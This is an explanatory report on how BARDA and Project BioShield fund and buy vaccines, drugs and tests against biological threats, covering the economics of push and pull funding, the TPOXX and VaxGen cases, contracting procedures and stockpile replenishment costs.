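# BARDA as a funder of AI-enabled medical countermeasures

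## Why the government pays for medicines against biological threats

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is an office of the US Department of Health and Human Services. It pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for emergencies such as a bioterrorist attack or a pandemic, and it buys some of the resulting products. BARDA is part of the department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which also runs the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal government's store of emergency medicines and supplies.

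A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, diagnostic or device for use against a pandemic or a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. Examples include smallpox vaccine and botulism antitoxin. Companies develop most medicines because they expect to sell them to patients, but few will develop a drug against a biological weapon for that reason.

### The missing market

A company developing a smallpox drug cannot estimate how many patients will need it, as it could for a diabetes drug. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, so demand depends on an attack or an accident that may never come. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) reports that, after the terrorist attacks of 2001, drug industry representatives gave this uncertainty as the reason for the shortage of countermeasures. They argued that the diseases were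 so infrequent that companies saw little reason to spend the hundreds of millions of dollars that a new treatment costs. ASPR still gives much the same explanation on its *Project Bioshield* page.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a drug against a possible weapon costs $300 million to develop, and that one in four such projects ends in an approved drug. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year, and that an attack would bring the company $2 billion in sales. Over 20 years on the market, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Expected revenue is then 0.25 × 0.18 × $2 billion, or about $90 million. That is less than a third of the development cost, so the company turns the project down.

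If the same drug would save 20,000 lives in an attack, and the government values each life at $10 million (again an invented figure), the expected benefit to the country is 0.25 × 0.18 × $200 billion, or $9 billion. The company cannot collect anything close to that. Its main customer is the government, and the Congressional Research Service points out that a developer has trouble knowing whether officials will buy the product for the stockpile, and at what price. If the government doesn't buy it, the company may have no other customer.

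Approval is also uncertain. A company normally proves that a drug works by giving it to some sick people and not to others. But no one has smallpox today, and deliberately infecting volunteers would be unethical. *Incentives for biodefense countermeasure development* (Matheny et al., 2007) examined the technical, regulatory and market risks and concluded that federal policy had until then attracted too little investment from industry.

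The lack of a commercial market matters most for products with a single purpose, such as an antiviral for a disease that no longer circulates. It matters less for a drug like Neupogen, which stimulates the growth of blood cells. Neupogen already had approval for other uses when the government bought it in 2013 to treat radiation injury, so its maker could earn back the cost of development from other sales.

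### Push and pull

Push funding helps pay for a product's development, whether or not the product succeeds. In the invented example, a push payment of $250 million would leave the company to cover $50 million, and an expected revenue of $90 million would then justify the project. The public would bear most of the loss in the three out of four cases where the drug fails.

Pull funding is money the government promises for a result, through a purchase contract or a prize. A promise to buy $1.2 billion of the finished drug, with a one-in-four chance of success, is worth $300 million to the company, so the project breaks even without an attack. The government pays nothing if the drug fails. But the company must raise the full $300 million before the government pays anything, and it will want a larger promise to make up for the wait. A big pharmaceutical firm may be able to raise the money and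 wait, but a small biotechnology company with one product and a few years of cash often can't.

Real programs mix push and pull funding. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) reports that in August 2026 BARDA expanded a prize competition to a total of $150 million. The competition is for antivirals that work across a whole family of viruses, such as the one that includes dengue and Zika. A prize is pull funding by definition, but the $2.5 million that each of the nine opening-stage winners receives is in effect push funding, because it pays for the next stage of laboratory work long before anyone knows whether a drug will emerge.

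### From the anthrax letters to BARDA

In the weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and US senators. The attacks exposed a public health system that was poorly coordinated and unprepared for bioterrorism, according to *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)*, a 2007 Congressional Research Service report on the law that created BARDA.

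Congress first tried pull funding. The Project BioShield Act, which President George W. Bush signed on July 21, 2004, set up a program to buy countermeasures against agents that the Department of Homeland Security had found to threaten national security. The government originally paid only on delivery, and the program's largest contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, collapsed in 2006.

A buyer for the finished product did little for a company that ran out of money while developing it. People in the field call the stage where this happens the "valley of death". GHTC (2024), a coalition that promotes research on global health, places it between basic research and product development, where projects most often fail. Academic laboratories and government institutes pay for discovery. Clinical trials and a reliable manufacturing process come later and cost far more, and the company still has nothing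 to sell at that point.

Congress responded with the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which Bush signed on December 19, 2006. The act was motivated partly by bioterrorism, but also by Hurricane Katrina, which had overwhelmed the federal response on the Gulf Coast, and by a new strain of avian flu that was spreading across Asia and Europe while Congress considered the bill. The act created BARDA to fund late-stage development directly, known as push funding, in addition to the government's existing promise to buy products. It also allowed purchase contracts to include milestone payments, which a company could keep even if it never delivered a product.

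BARDA's legal remit is "advanced research and development", which the U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* defines as work that mostly comes after basic research and preclinical development and that relates to making a product on a commercial scale, in a form that meets the requirements for approval. The definition includes testing a product for approval, developing animal models, improving shelf life and keeping spare factory capacity in the United States.

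The statute also directs the health secretary to promote innovation that cuts the time and cost of this work. For that purpose, BARDA may fund "research tools", a category that expressly includes computer systems and software. BARDA can therefore pay for computational methods that help develop many products, as well as for the products themselves.

BARDA's priorities come from the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), an interagency body that the health department set up in 2006 and Congress wrote into law in 2019. According to ASPR (2026), Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies assess deliberate threats, and health specialists consider where a new natural pathogen might appear. The member agencies then plan which countermeasures to develop and buy.

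### One drug from laboratory to stockpile

The smallpox drug TPOXX (tecovirimat) went through every stage of this system. Merchlinsky, Albright and colleagues (2019) tell its history in *The development and approval of tecoviromat (TPOXX®), the first antiviral against smallpox*. They write as insiders, having worked at the agencies that backed the drug: BARDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

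In 2002 an institute at NIH, which funds most of the government's early medical research, began searching existing chemical collections for smallpox drugs. Researchers screened more than 300,000 compounds against two safer relatives of the smallpox virus and found possible activity in nine chemical families. With the best candidate, the virus could still copy itself but could not spread from cell to cell, which gave the immune system time to clear the infection. NIH then paid for early manufacturing work, the first animal studies and the first safety trials in people.

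Many candidates stall at about this point. The National Academies reported from a 2010 workshop that promising products were often not far enough along for BARDA to take over, and that research at NIH and the Defense Department did not always match the threats the government ranked highest. TPOXX, a smallpox treatment, did move on to BARDA, which in May 2011 awarded the drug's developer, SIGA Technologies of New York, a $433 million contract. According to AFCEA's *SIGA Technologies Awarded Potential $2.8 Billion for Smallpox Treatment*, the contract covered two million treatment courses, which works out to about $217 each, with options for much more.

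SIGA still had to make the drug in bulk and show that it worked. BARDA's manufacturing specialists helped refine a process that would yield the right form of the molecule in the quantity the stockpile needed. Showing that the drug worked was harder, because nobody could run an ordinary efficacy trial.

The way around this was the Animal Rule, a route that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in 2002. Under it the agency accepts efficacy data from animals when human efficacy trials would be unethical or infeasible. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* sets out four conditions:

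- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent does its harm and how the product prevents it.
- The product works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that researchers have studied well enough for the purpose.
- The animal studies measure something that matters to patients, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
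- The data allow the choice of a dose that should be effective in people.

The company must still test safety in humans. For TPOXX, meeting the conditions took years of argument and experiment. Smallpox virus naturally infects only humans, and in monkeys it caused either little illness or a disease unlike the usual human one. In December 2011 a committee of outside advisers told the FDA that studies could use related viruses in other animals instead. BARDA then hired contract laboratories to develop a rabbit model and a mouse model, and it offered the data to every company working on smallpox drugs, which a single firm would have had little reason to do for its competitors.

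In the rabbit studies, every animal on placebo became so ill that researchers had to put it down, while nearly every treated animal survived. The FDA relied on monkeys to set the human dose, and they needed higher levels of the drug than rabbits did. SIGA then ran a safety trial in 449 healthy adults, of whom 359 took TPOXX. The lowest drug levels in their blood between doses were four to eight times those in monkeys on an effective dose. These results support a careful inference that TPOXX would work in people, but nobody has measured how well it works in a person with smallpox. The FDA requires the labeling of any product it approves this way to explain that the efficacy evidence came from animals alone.

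The first courses of TPOXX entered the government's stockpile in early 2013, before the drug was approved, because there was enough data to support an emergency use authorization. Under such an authorization, the FDA allows an unapproved product, or an unapproved use of an approved product, during an emergency. The agent must be capable of causing serious or life-threatening disease, and there must be reason to believe that the product may be effective. Its known and potential benefits must outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. The standard of proof is lower than for approval, and doctors can give the drug widely without treating each patient as a subject in a clinical trial, which could matter a good deal in a smallpox outbreak.

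The FDA approved TPOXX capsules on July 13, 2018. SIGA had already delivered two million courses, the last in September 2017. The drug took about eleven years to get from the first screening program to the stockpile, and sixteen to reach approval.

The government's role continues after approval because medicines expire. Funding for TPOXX capsules is now moving from Project BioShield to the stockpile's own budget. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) puts the cost of supplying them at $276.9 million for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. It also credits BARDA's investments with 110 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances as of March 2026. That figure measures success at getting products through review, not whether enough of each is in stock. The lack of a commercial market that kept companies away at the start also continues after approval, and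 ASPR warns in the same document that products without one may be lost unless the stockpile gets more money.

### Faster attack, faster defense

Artificial intelligence could speed up the development of both medicines and biological weapons. A system that helps chemists find an antiviral might save years of searching, and a system with similar knowledge might help someone choose or produce a pathogen. Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones to lower overall risk. The order matters because a vaccine is worth far more if it is ready before an attacker can produce the pathogen.

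BARDA was created to pay for protection that the market neglects, and its legal powers cover software as well as drugs. But screening compounds was only the first step in developing the smallpox drug TPOXX, and most of the sixteen years of work came after it. Whether a public funder can use AI to develop such medicines sooner depends on how much of that later work can go faster and whether funding lasts until the product is in the stockpile.

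## How BARDA funds late-stage development

A company that wants BARDA to pay for part of a countermeasure's development can apply at almost any time through a standing invitation called the Broad Agency Announcement. BARDA has kept one open in some form since 2008. The announcement covers only research and development; BARDA buys finished products mainly through Project BioShield and supports factories through separate manufacturing programs. According to ASPR's 2027 budget request, the *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*, Congress gave BARDA $1.05 billion for advanced research and development in fiscal year 2026. That amount includes BARDA's staff costs.

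### From first meeting to full proposal

BARDA's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026) encourages applicants to begin with a meeting through the TechWatch program. The company presents its product to BARDA's scientists, program managers and contracting staff, and to officials from the other agencies in PHEMCE. These staff and officials can suggest ways around technical or regulatory problems and explain how the product might fit BARDA's needs. A company can ask for a meeting even if BARDA isn't currently seeking that kind of product. ASPR now describes TechWatch as the single point of entry for developers looking for a federal funder.

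To apply for money, the company must propose work in one of the announcement's "areas of interest". The March 2026 version lists twelve, from vaccines to treatments for burns and blast injuries, though one area is suspended. BARDA's guide for applicants divides them into narrower topics, such as botulism antitoxins, home influenza tests and AI software for ultrasound images. For most products, BARDA also sets a minimum technology readiness level, a grade on a standard scale of how far a product has developed. It refers companies whose products fall below the minimum to NIH's infectious disease institute or to other agencies that fund earlier work.

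The company can then call the BARDA specialist for its area, which takes little effort and may save it from preparing a hopeless application. Next, it submits a short written summary, which contractors often call a white paper. The summary has a one-page chart and up to ten pages on the product, the development plan and the rough cost, along with short biographies of the key staff. A program manager judges its technical merit and relevance, and BARDA promises an answer of "interested" or "not interested" within 120 days. Because BARDA classes this stage as market research, a company that it turns down receives written technical comments but no formal debriefing. The company may still submit a full proposal, though BARDA strongly recommends revising the summary first.

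The full proposal takes much more work. The technical volume can run to 120 pages with attachments, and the company must also submit a detailed cost volume and its official correspondence with the FDA. It cannot charge the cost of writing the proposal directly to any resulting contract.

Reviewers give the most weight to the product's relevance to BARDA's program, then to scientific merit, and then to the company's abilities and experience. Cost counts for less than these three factors combined. One of the eight equally weighted points under relevance is whether the product has "sustainable commercial value". This criterion makes sense for BARDA, which would otherwise have to keep buying a product to keep it available, but it counts against products with few buyers besides the government, such as a smallpox drug.

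BARDA also does not fund gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. Reviewers check which strains a company plans to use, and an unacceptable rating on this point is enough to disqualify the proposal.

BARDA allows itself another 120 days to respond to the full proposal. If it uses all the time at both stages, the company waits 240 days, or about eight months, in addition to the time it spends writing. A rating of "acceptable" only allows negotiations to begin, and BARDA may still turn the proposal down because it has other priorities or too little money. BARDA said it rewrote the announcement partly to shorten the time to award.

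### Base periods, options and milestones

Development programs typically last for years, and BARDA commits to them in stages. Under the announcement, companies must divide work lasting more than a year into separate segments. The contract begins with a base period, and later segments can be options that only the government can exercise. Before each new segment, the company must meet a "go/no-go" milestone for the work to continue, such as survival in an animal study or a batch of drug that meets the FDA's manufacturing standards.

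IAVI (2021), a nonprofit vaccine developer, announced a BARDA award of this kind worth up to $126 million. The award funded preclinical work, with options to take a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, as far as a Phase II trial, the middle stage of human testing. Other options covered work on a vaccine against Marburg virus. IAVI would receive the full amount only if BARDA exercised the options.

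This arrangement limits how much BARDA spends on projects that fail. In a hypothetical example, a contract is worth up to $150 million: $20 million for the base period, $40 million for a first option and $90 million for a second. If 60 percent of such projects pass the first milestone, and half of those pass the second, BARDA can expect to spend an average of $71 million per project ($20 million + 0.6 × $40 million + 0.3 × $90 million). If it committed the full $150 million to each project at the start, it would spend more than twice as much, and most of the money would go to projects that later failed.

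The company has to keep its staff and reserve factory time while it waits for BARDA to decide whether to fund the next segment. Passing a milestone does not guarantee that funding, which also depends on BARDA's priorities and on Congress. For a small firm, a long gap between segments could be nearly as damaging as a failed experiment.

BARDA monitors the work between milestones through reports and monthly invoices. The company must link its schedule to a budget and give immediate notice if it expects to overspend by any amount or to leave more than 10 percent unspent. If the company breaks the FDA's manufacturing rules badly enough to affect the product's safety, purity or potency, it has 30 days to fix the problem before BARDA may end the contract.

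### Who pays and who owns the results

BARDA normally reimburses a company for the cost of the work. It asks applicants to propose either sharing those costs or recovering them without a profit, although it can agree to other terms, including a fee. The company's share should depend on how much the work is likely to improve its expertise or competitive position. A firm that could sell its antibiotic to hospitals should therefore contribute more than one whose only likely customer is the government. Federal money can cover salaries only up to a limit, and the company needs an accounting system that can track reimbursable costs, which a young biotechnology firm may have to set up.

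Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 and later federal policy, a contractor can usually hold the patent on something it invents with government money, while the government receives a license to use the invention. The contractor must report such inventions and give the health department certain project data, and the department may inspect any other data it considers relevant. Applicants must also disclose any patent or license that could restrict the government's later use of what they deliver.

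BARDA also has some control over publication. Researchers must send the agency a manuscript at least 30 days before submitting it to a journal, and the published article and datasets must be open to the public.

### The Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle

The Broad Agency Announcement suits a company that has a product and wants a funder. During an outbreak, however, BARDA knows what product it wants and has to find someone to make it quickly. After the COVID-19 pandemic, BARDA called for a "more specific and rapid acquisition vehicle". It then sought a firm to run one, the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle, as a complement to the announcement (BARDA, 2023). Cooper (2023), in *HHS BARDA Seeks Consortium to Manage Potential $10B Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle*, reported that the vehicle could last ten years, with up to $10 billion in spending.

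The vehicle is a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations that work on pandemic influenza, emerging infectious diseases and other biological threats. BARDA created it with an other transaction agreement, a type of federal agreement exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. BARDA can also use such agreements under the Broad Agency Announcement, but the consortium adds a manager, a firm called Advanced Technology International, and a standard set of terms. Members agree to those terms when they apply, which leaves less to negotiate after BARDA chooses a winner.

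New organizations can join the consortium, but they must be members by the time they submit a proposal. BARDA issues a request for a particular product or service, the manager checks that proposals are complete, and the government selects the winners. In July 2026, for example, the diagnostics company Sapphiros (2026) announced a $12.4 million agreement through the consortium for rapid molecular tests for biological threats.

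On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an Ebola outbreak that scientists traced to Bundibugyo virus, a species with no licensed vaccine and none in human trials. BARDA's *Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak Response Vaccines (BundiVx)* (2026), a request to consortium members, came out 27 days later, on June 11. By then Congo had 598 confirmed cases and 115 confirmed deaths. BARDA offered about $75 million for one to three awards and gave applicants 15 days to apply, which it later extended to 21.

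BARDA could ask for proposals so quickly because it kept the request narrow. Applicants had to use the same technology as the existing vaccine against the Zaire species of Ebola virus, in which a modified livestock virus carries an Ebola protein into the body. They also needed experience making such vaccines and had to be working already with a manufacturer on the process they proposed. The base period covered development of the manufacturing process, up to a trial production run. Options covered up to 10,000 doses for early trials, animal studies, a first trial in people, and further batches of up to 100,000 doses. The sequence closely resembles that of a contract under the Broad Agency Announcement, but BARDA had written most of it before any company applied.

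Some of the terms also differ. In the Bundibugyo request, BARDA encouraged companies to share costs but did not require it. It expected unlimited rights to the data they delivered, which would let it use and share the data for almost any purpose. A company worried about exposing its methods to competitors could propose narrower rights, but BARDA would have to approve them. BARDA could also keep good proposals it did not fund at first in a "basket" for two years and fund them later without a new competition. That would be useful if the outbreak grew or the first vaccine failed.

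Other requests have moved more slowly. BARDA gave applicants a month to respond to *Central Influenza and Emerging Infectious Diseases Vaccine Immunogenicity Laboratory Services* (2024) and 108 days to respond to *Rapid Pandemic Influenza and Emerging Infectious Disease Vaccine Development and Response Capability* (2024). In August 2026 it circulated a draft of *New Vaccine Platforms* (2026), a plan to spend about $160 million on up to six technologies that developers could adapt to different diseases. Applicants will first submit a five-page summary, and only those BARDA invites will write a full proposal. BARDA told them to expect work to begin during fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027.

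After an application deadline, BARDA can still take months to choose developers and negotiate awards. For the Bundibugyo vaccines, it aimed to start work by the end of September 2026. By October 28, IAVI (2026) had announced a $36 million award from BARDA for a single-dose Bundibugyo vaccine. If that award came from the June request, no more than 139 days passed between the request and the announcement, which is less than the 240 days BARDA may take for its two replies under the Broad Agency Announcement. But this would be weak evidence of the usual time to award, because it is a single case from an emergency in which BARDA accepted only experienced developers.

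### Help besides money

A small company may have a good vaccine but no laboratory licensed to test it against a deadly virus. BARDA therefore offers "core services," which it says include a network for animal studies, flexible manufacturing facilities, and specialists in manufacturing, regulation, quality control and clinical trials. The animal network is particularly useful for products that must rely on the FDA's Animal Rule, as TPOXX did.

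Shared laboratories also make it easier to compare products. If two companies measure immune responses with different tests, officials may not be able to tell which vaccine produced the stronger response. In 2024, BARDA sought a central laboratory to measure responses to influenza and emerging-disease vaccines.

BARDA went further with the Bundibugyo vaccines, requiring applicants to supply their vaccine to BARDA, or to a partner of its choice, for testing. It expected that other organizations might do some of the animal studies. It also left the final design of the first human trial for later discussion, but wanted the trial to show how soon an immune response appears after one dose. In an outbreak, a vaccine that takes effect within days may be more useful than one that protects for years, but a company planning for ordinary sales might well design its trial around lasting protection.

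ASPR reports that BARDA gave technical assistance to 80 manufacturers in fiscal year 2025, against a target of 75. The target falls to 45 for each of the next two years. These figures count the manufacturers that received help, but do not show whether the help saved them time or kept a product from failing.

### The approval count and the annual targets

BARDA's best-known measure of success is the number of FDA decisions in favor of products it has supported. ASPR reported 109 such decisions in January 2026 and, in its multiyear budget, 110 by March. The total combines drug approvals, licensures of vaccines and other biological products, and clearances of devices and diagnostic tests. The FDA usually clears a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is an easier standard than the one for new drugs.

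The total of 110 includes new uses for existing products and diagnostic clearances as well as new medicines. ASPR's list of recent successes includes Emblaveo, a newly licensed antibiotic combination; new uses for Silverlon, an existing wound dressing; and three diagnostic clearances. Two of the clearances were for devices that detect antibiotic resistance, and the third expanded the use of an existing test panel for biological threats. All of these may be worth having, but the total gives an addition to a test panel the same weight as the first treatment for a disease.

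BARDA's development and purchasing programs produced ten newly licensed countermeasures in fiscal year 2025, against a target of four. This is a good result, but approvals mostly reflect decisions BARDA made years earlier, as with TPOXX. Some of the ten also received emergency money from Congress on top of BARDA's regular budget. ASPR has kept the target at four for 2026 and 2027, so BARDA could meet it with fewer than half as many newly licensed products.

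BARDA missed its other product target for 2025, which was to make one new countermeasure eligible for the FDA to consider for emergency use. Missing a target of one may be bad luck, but the measure matters because in a sudden attack or outbreak, doctors may need a product that the FDA has not yet approved.

Neither measure shows what would have happened without BARDA. Companies often have several funders, and each can claim the same success. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine development, committed more than $60 million to four Bundibugyo vaccine candidates that BARDA is also funding, and the US State Department pledged CEPI another $50 million for its response to the outbreak. If one of the vaccines is approved, BARDA may add it to its total, but that total does not measure how much sooner the vaccine arrived because of BARDA's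 money.

BARDA's selection process also makes its contribution harder to measure. Reviewers prefer mature products from experienced companies, which are more likely to succeed with or without federal support. Suppose BARDA funds 20 projects and eight win approval. If five of the eight would have reached the market anyway with private money, BARDA's contribution is three extra products, plus any time it saved on the other five.

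The case that BARDA's funding made a difference is strongest for products with no commercial market. It is hard to see who else would have paid for TPOXX, for example, but the case is weaker for an antibiotic that hospitals can use every day. A better test would compare the products BARDA funded with those its reviewers rated acceptable but it turned down for lack of money. The two groups would be similar in quality, so a large gap in approval rates or time to approval would be good evidence that BARDA's support made the difference.

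## Project BioShield: a guaranteed buyer for listed threats

BARDA's development contracts help a company finish a product, but the company still needs a customer. Through Project BioShield, the government agrees to buy a countermeasure at a set price, sometimes years before the FDA approves it. Congress gave the program $850 million for fiscal year 2026, according to ASPR's 2027 budget request. BARDA can spend that money only on countermeasures for threats that the Department of Homeland Security has officially identified.

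### From threat to purchase

Under the U.S. Code (2010), the Department of Homeland Security must keep assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents and decide which ones threaten the population seriously enough to affect national security. Each such finding is called a material threat determination. The department has identified 17 of these threats, including anthrax, smallpox, plague, botulinum toxin, and the Ebola and Marburg viruses.

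A determination makes an agent eligible for BioShield money but does not commit the government to buy anything. It does not compare the agent's danger with that of other agents or set a priority for buying products against it, according to *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The health department makes those choices. ASPR consults PHEMCE and sets a requirement, which specifies the kind and amount of product the country needs. BARDA can then sign a purchase contract.

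The product does not need FDA approval yet. It can qualify if the data support a reasonable expectation of approval within a set period, which was eight years in the 2010 law and ten in a later edition of the U.S. Code. An emergency use authorization is also enough. An early contract gives a company something to show investors, but it also lets the government commit to a product that is far from ready.

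BARDA cannot spend BioShield money through other transaction agreements, as ASPR notes in its multiyear budget. This prevents BARDA from spending that money through the consortium it used to request Bundibugyo vaccines. BioShield money could buy a vaccine developed through the consortium only under a separate contract.

When the product is ready, the company either ships it to the Strategic National Stockpile or stores it as vendor-managed inventory. Vendor-managed inventory suits a product with ordinary customers, because the company can sell older doses before they expire and replace them, but a smallpox drug has almost no such customers. The U.S. Code also lets the health secretary pay a company to hold factory capacity in reserve.

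The US military also buys anthrax vaccine, which it gives to troops. In 2007 GAO found that more than $100 million worth of the stockpile's anthrax vaccine was likely to expire each year, while the Defense Department bought the same vaccine separately. GAO recommended a shared inventory from which the military would use the oldest doses first. Officials had discussed the idea in 2004, but questions came up about transferring money between departments and about who would protect the manufacturer from lawsuits.

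Once the FDA approves a product, responsibility for buying it can pass from BioShield to the stockpile's own budget.

### The VaxGen contract

BioShield's first contract was also its largest. In November 2004 the health department ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small California company, for $877.5 million, or $11.70 a dose. The order would cover 25 million people, because the new vaccine would require three doses rather than the six over 18 months required by the existing vaccine, BioThrax. VaxGen had two years to deliver the first 25 million doses and would not be paid until it did, according to *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006), a report from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

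Estimates of the vaccine's chance of success varied widely. One ASPR official told GAO that it had seemed to be 80 to 90 percent when the department signed the contract. A key VaxGen official gave the company's estimate as 10 to 15 percent. Industry experts said that a vaccine at that stage usually had about a 30 percent chance and needed another five to eight years of work.

Based on VaxGen's own estimate of its odds, the contract's expected revenue was only $88 million to $132 million. The company spent $175 million developing the vaccine, according to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract*. VaxGen officials told GAO that they had signed anyway because they counted on the government to be flexible about the deadline. Large drug companies mostly stayed away from BioShield, leaving it to small firms. Payment on delivery therefore seems to have attracted the companies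 least able to withstand a delay.

The vaccine's main problem was that it might lose potency in storage. NIH was still paying VaxGen to study this under earlier development contracts when the purchase contract began, and NIH officials thought it was too soon for a BioShield purchase. NIH later canceled some of its own milestones to free up money for earlier ones that VaxGen was struggling to meet. VaxGen never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientist left during the clinical trials.

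The government also made the task harder. In June 2005, seven months after the award, the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence it would want before allowing emergency use of an unapproved product. NIH officials told GAO that the guidance described a product 85 to 90 percent of the way to approval, whereas they had assumed that BioShield would accept one about 30 percent of the way there. ASPR also bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap. The FDA can authorize an unapproved product only if there is no adequate approved alternative, so it told VaxGen that the new vaccine would be used only after the BioThrax ran out.

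In May 2006 ASPR gave VaxGen two more years to begin deliveries. But that November the FDA stopped the company from starting its next trial because of the stability problem. VaxGen missed a December 18 deadline to begin the trial, and the government canceled the contract the next day. The company stopped developing the vaccine in May 2007, according to CIDRAP's *VaxGen stops work on anthrax vaccine, seeks partner* (2007).

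The contract protected the government's purchase money, as pull funding should, but after two years the country still had no new vaccine. The case does not test pull funding alone, because NIH had paid for some of the development and the shifting requirements would have hurt a company under any kind of contract. A higher price would not have made the vaccine stable, but the payment terms did make the problem harder to fix. BioShield guaranteed a buyer for a finished vaccine, but VaxGen still carried the risk of failing to finish one and had to seek more money from investors when the work took longer than planned.

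On the day VaxGen's contract was cancelled, President Bush signed the law that created BARDA. The law allowed milestone payments of up to half the value of a BioShield contract before delivery. Half of VaxGen's contract would have been about $439 million, two and a half times what the company spent on the vaccine. Some of that money would have depended on milestones VaxGen missed, but the company could have been paid for those it met.

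### Push and pull in numbers

A hypothetical example shows why companies often need development funding as well as a purchase promise. Suppose a vaccine costs $300 million to develop, in present value, and has a 30 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the government will buy it in year 6, earning the company $1.2 billion in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of making the doses). The company discounts future money at 12 percent a year because its investors expect a high return for the risk and the wait.

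The purchase is then worth 0.30 × $1.2 billion ÷ 1.12⁶, or about $182 million today. Since development costs $300 million, the company expects to lose $118 million and turns the project down. If BARDA pays 70 percent of the development cost, the company's share falls to $90 million, and it expects to gain about $92 million.

The government could also make the project worthwhile with a bigger purchase and no development funding, but the company would then need a gross profit of about $1.97 billion to break even. Paying earlier makes sense for the government because it can borrow more cheaply than a small biotechnology company can raise money. Suppose the government discounts future spending at 3 percent and all the development spending comes at the start. Leaving aside the cost of making the doses, the bigger purchase would cost it an expected $496 million in today's money. If BARDA pays 70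 percent of development, a purchase yielding $592 million in gross profit is enough, and the two payments together cost about $359 million.

That saving depends on BARDA choosing good candidates. A company that pays only $90 million of a $300 million project has less reason to abandon a weak candidate, and BARDA loses the money it put in whenever a candidate fails. BARDA's staged development contracts limit this loss.

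The example assumes that the government keeps its promise, but a company may doubt that, since officials can change their priorities or run out of money during the six years before the purchase. With BARDA paying 70 percent, the project breaks even when the company puts the chance of the purchase at 49 percent ($90 million ÷ $182 million). Without that help, the project loses money even if the company is certain the purchase will happen.

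Companies had some reason to doubt that BioShield would buy their products. Congress set aside $5.593 billion in advance for purchases from 2004 to 2013, but later canceled or transferred $2.291 billion, about 41 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of the transferred money paid for advanced development of countermeasures, which could still benefit companies, but less was left for the purchases they had hoped for when they invested. BioShield now depends on annual appropriations, which give companies even less assurance about a purchase six years away.

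### What BioShield has bought

ASPR reports in a budget request that BioShield has supported 39 products since 2007 and that 27 of them have reached the stockpile or vendor-managed inventory. (A performance table in the same request gives the second figure as 34.) The other 12 are not necessarily failures, because some products are still in development. The count also begins after the VaxGen contract ended, so it omits the program's most expensive failure. ASPR's target was 43 supported products by fiscal year 2025.

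Emergencies provide better evidence of the program's value. ASPR says two vaccines and six treatments funded through BioShield have been used in recent responses. They include Ebola vaccines and treatments, botulism antitoxins, and smallpox products that health officials used against mpox, a disease caused by a related virus. If BioShield had bought nothing for smallpox, the country would have had far less to use when mpox spread in 2022.

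BioShield increasingly buys medicines that hospitals also use. In August 2026 BARDA ordered $36.9 million worth of the antibiotic cefiderocol from the Japanese company Shionogi, according to CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats*. The FDA had already approved the drug for complicated urinary tract infections and some kinds of pneumonia caught in hospital. It can cross the outer membrane that protects some bacteria from other antibiotics.

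The order is the first option under an April contract worth up to $482 million. The contract also covers a US manufacturing site, studies in children with pneumonia, and research on whether the drug works against plague and melioidosis, a bacterial disease also on Homeland Security's list. BARDA is taking much less technical risk than it did with VaxGen because it is buying an approved drug from an established company. The purchase will do more for biodefense if the plague and melioidosis studies succeed, but the drug can treat resistant hospital infections either way. Shionogi has hospital customers, so it depends less on the government to keep production going.

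### Who pays for replacements

A BioShield purchase covers only the first supply of a product, which then has to be replenished for as long as the threat remains. The stockpile took over two products from BioShield in fiscal year 2025, and ASPR expects it to take over up to 11 more by the end of fiscal year 2029. A table in ASPR's multiyear budget gives the five-year cost of replenishing all 13 as $2.81 billion, but the text next to it gives $854 million. The figures here come from the table because it lists each product's annual cost.

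| Threat | Products | Estimated cost, fiscal 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation and burns | Leukine, Neulasta, Silverlon | $743 million |
| Smallpox | Jynneos, TPOXX capsules, intravenous TPOXX | $685 million |
| Anthrax | Anthim, Cyfendus, Nuzyra | $555 million |
| Ebola | Inmazeb, Ervebo, Ebanga | $549 million |
| Botulism | Botulism antitoxin | $277 million |

Most of the cost comes in the last three years. It rises from $142 million in fiscal year 2026 to $784 million in 2027, but ASPR's 2027 request for the stockpile is $938 million excluding staff costs, the same as in 2026. The 13 products alone would take more than four-fifths of that. The rest would have to pay for warehouses, nerve agent antidotes, antibiotics and everything else in the stockpile. ASPR estimates that the stockpile would need $2.05 billion in 2027 to maintain its current inventory and take over the new products,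 not counting the cost of fully meeting PHEMCE's requirements.

Even the $2.81 billion is a reduced estimate. Earlier plans were based on the cost of meeting the full requirement for each product moving to the stockpile. ASPR cut the figures for Cyfendus, Jynneos, Ebanga and Inmazeb because the old ones did not match past funding or current production. The new total reflects what ASPR thinks it could plausibly buy, which would leave the country short of some of the quantities officials have said it needs.

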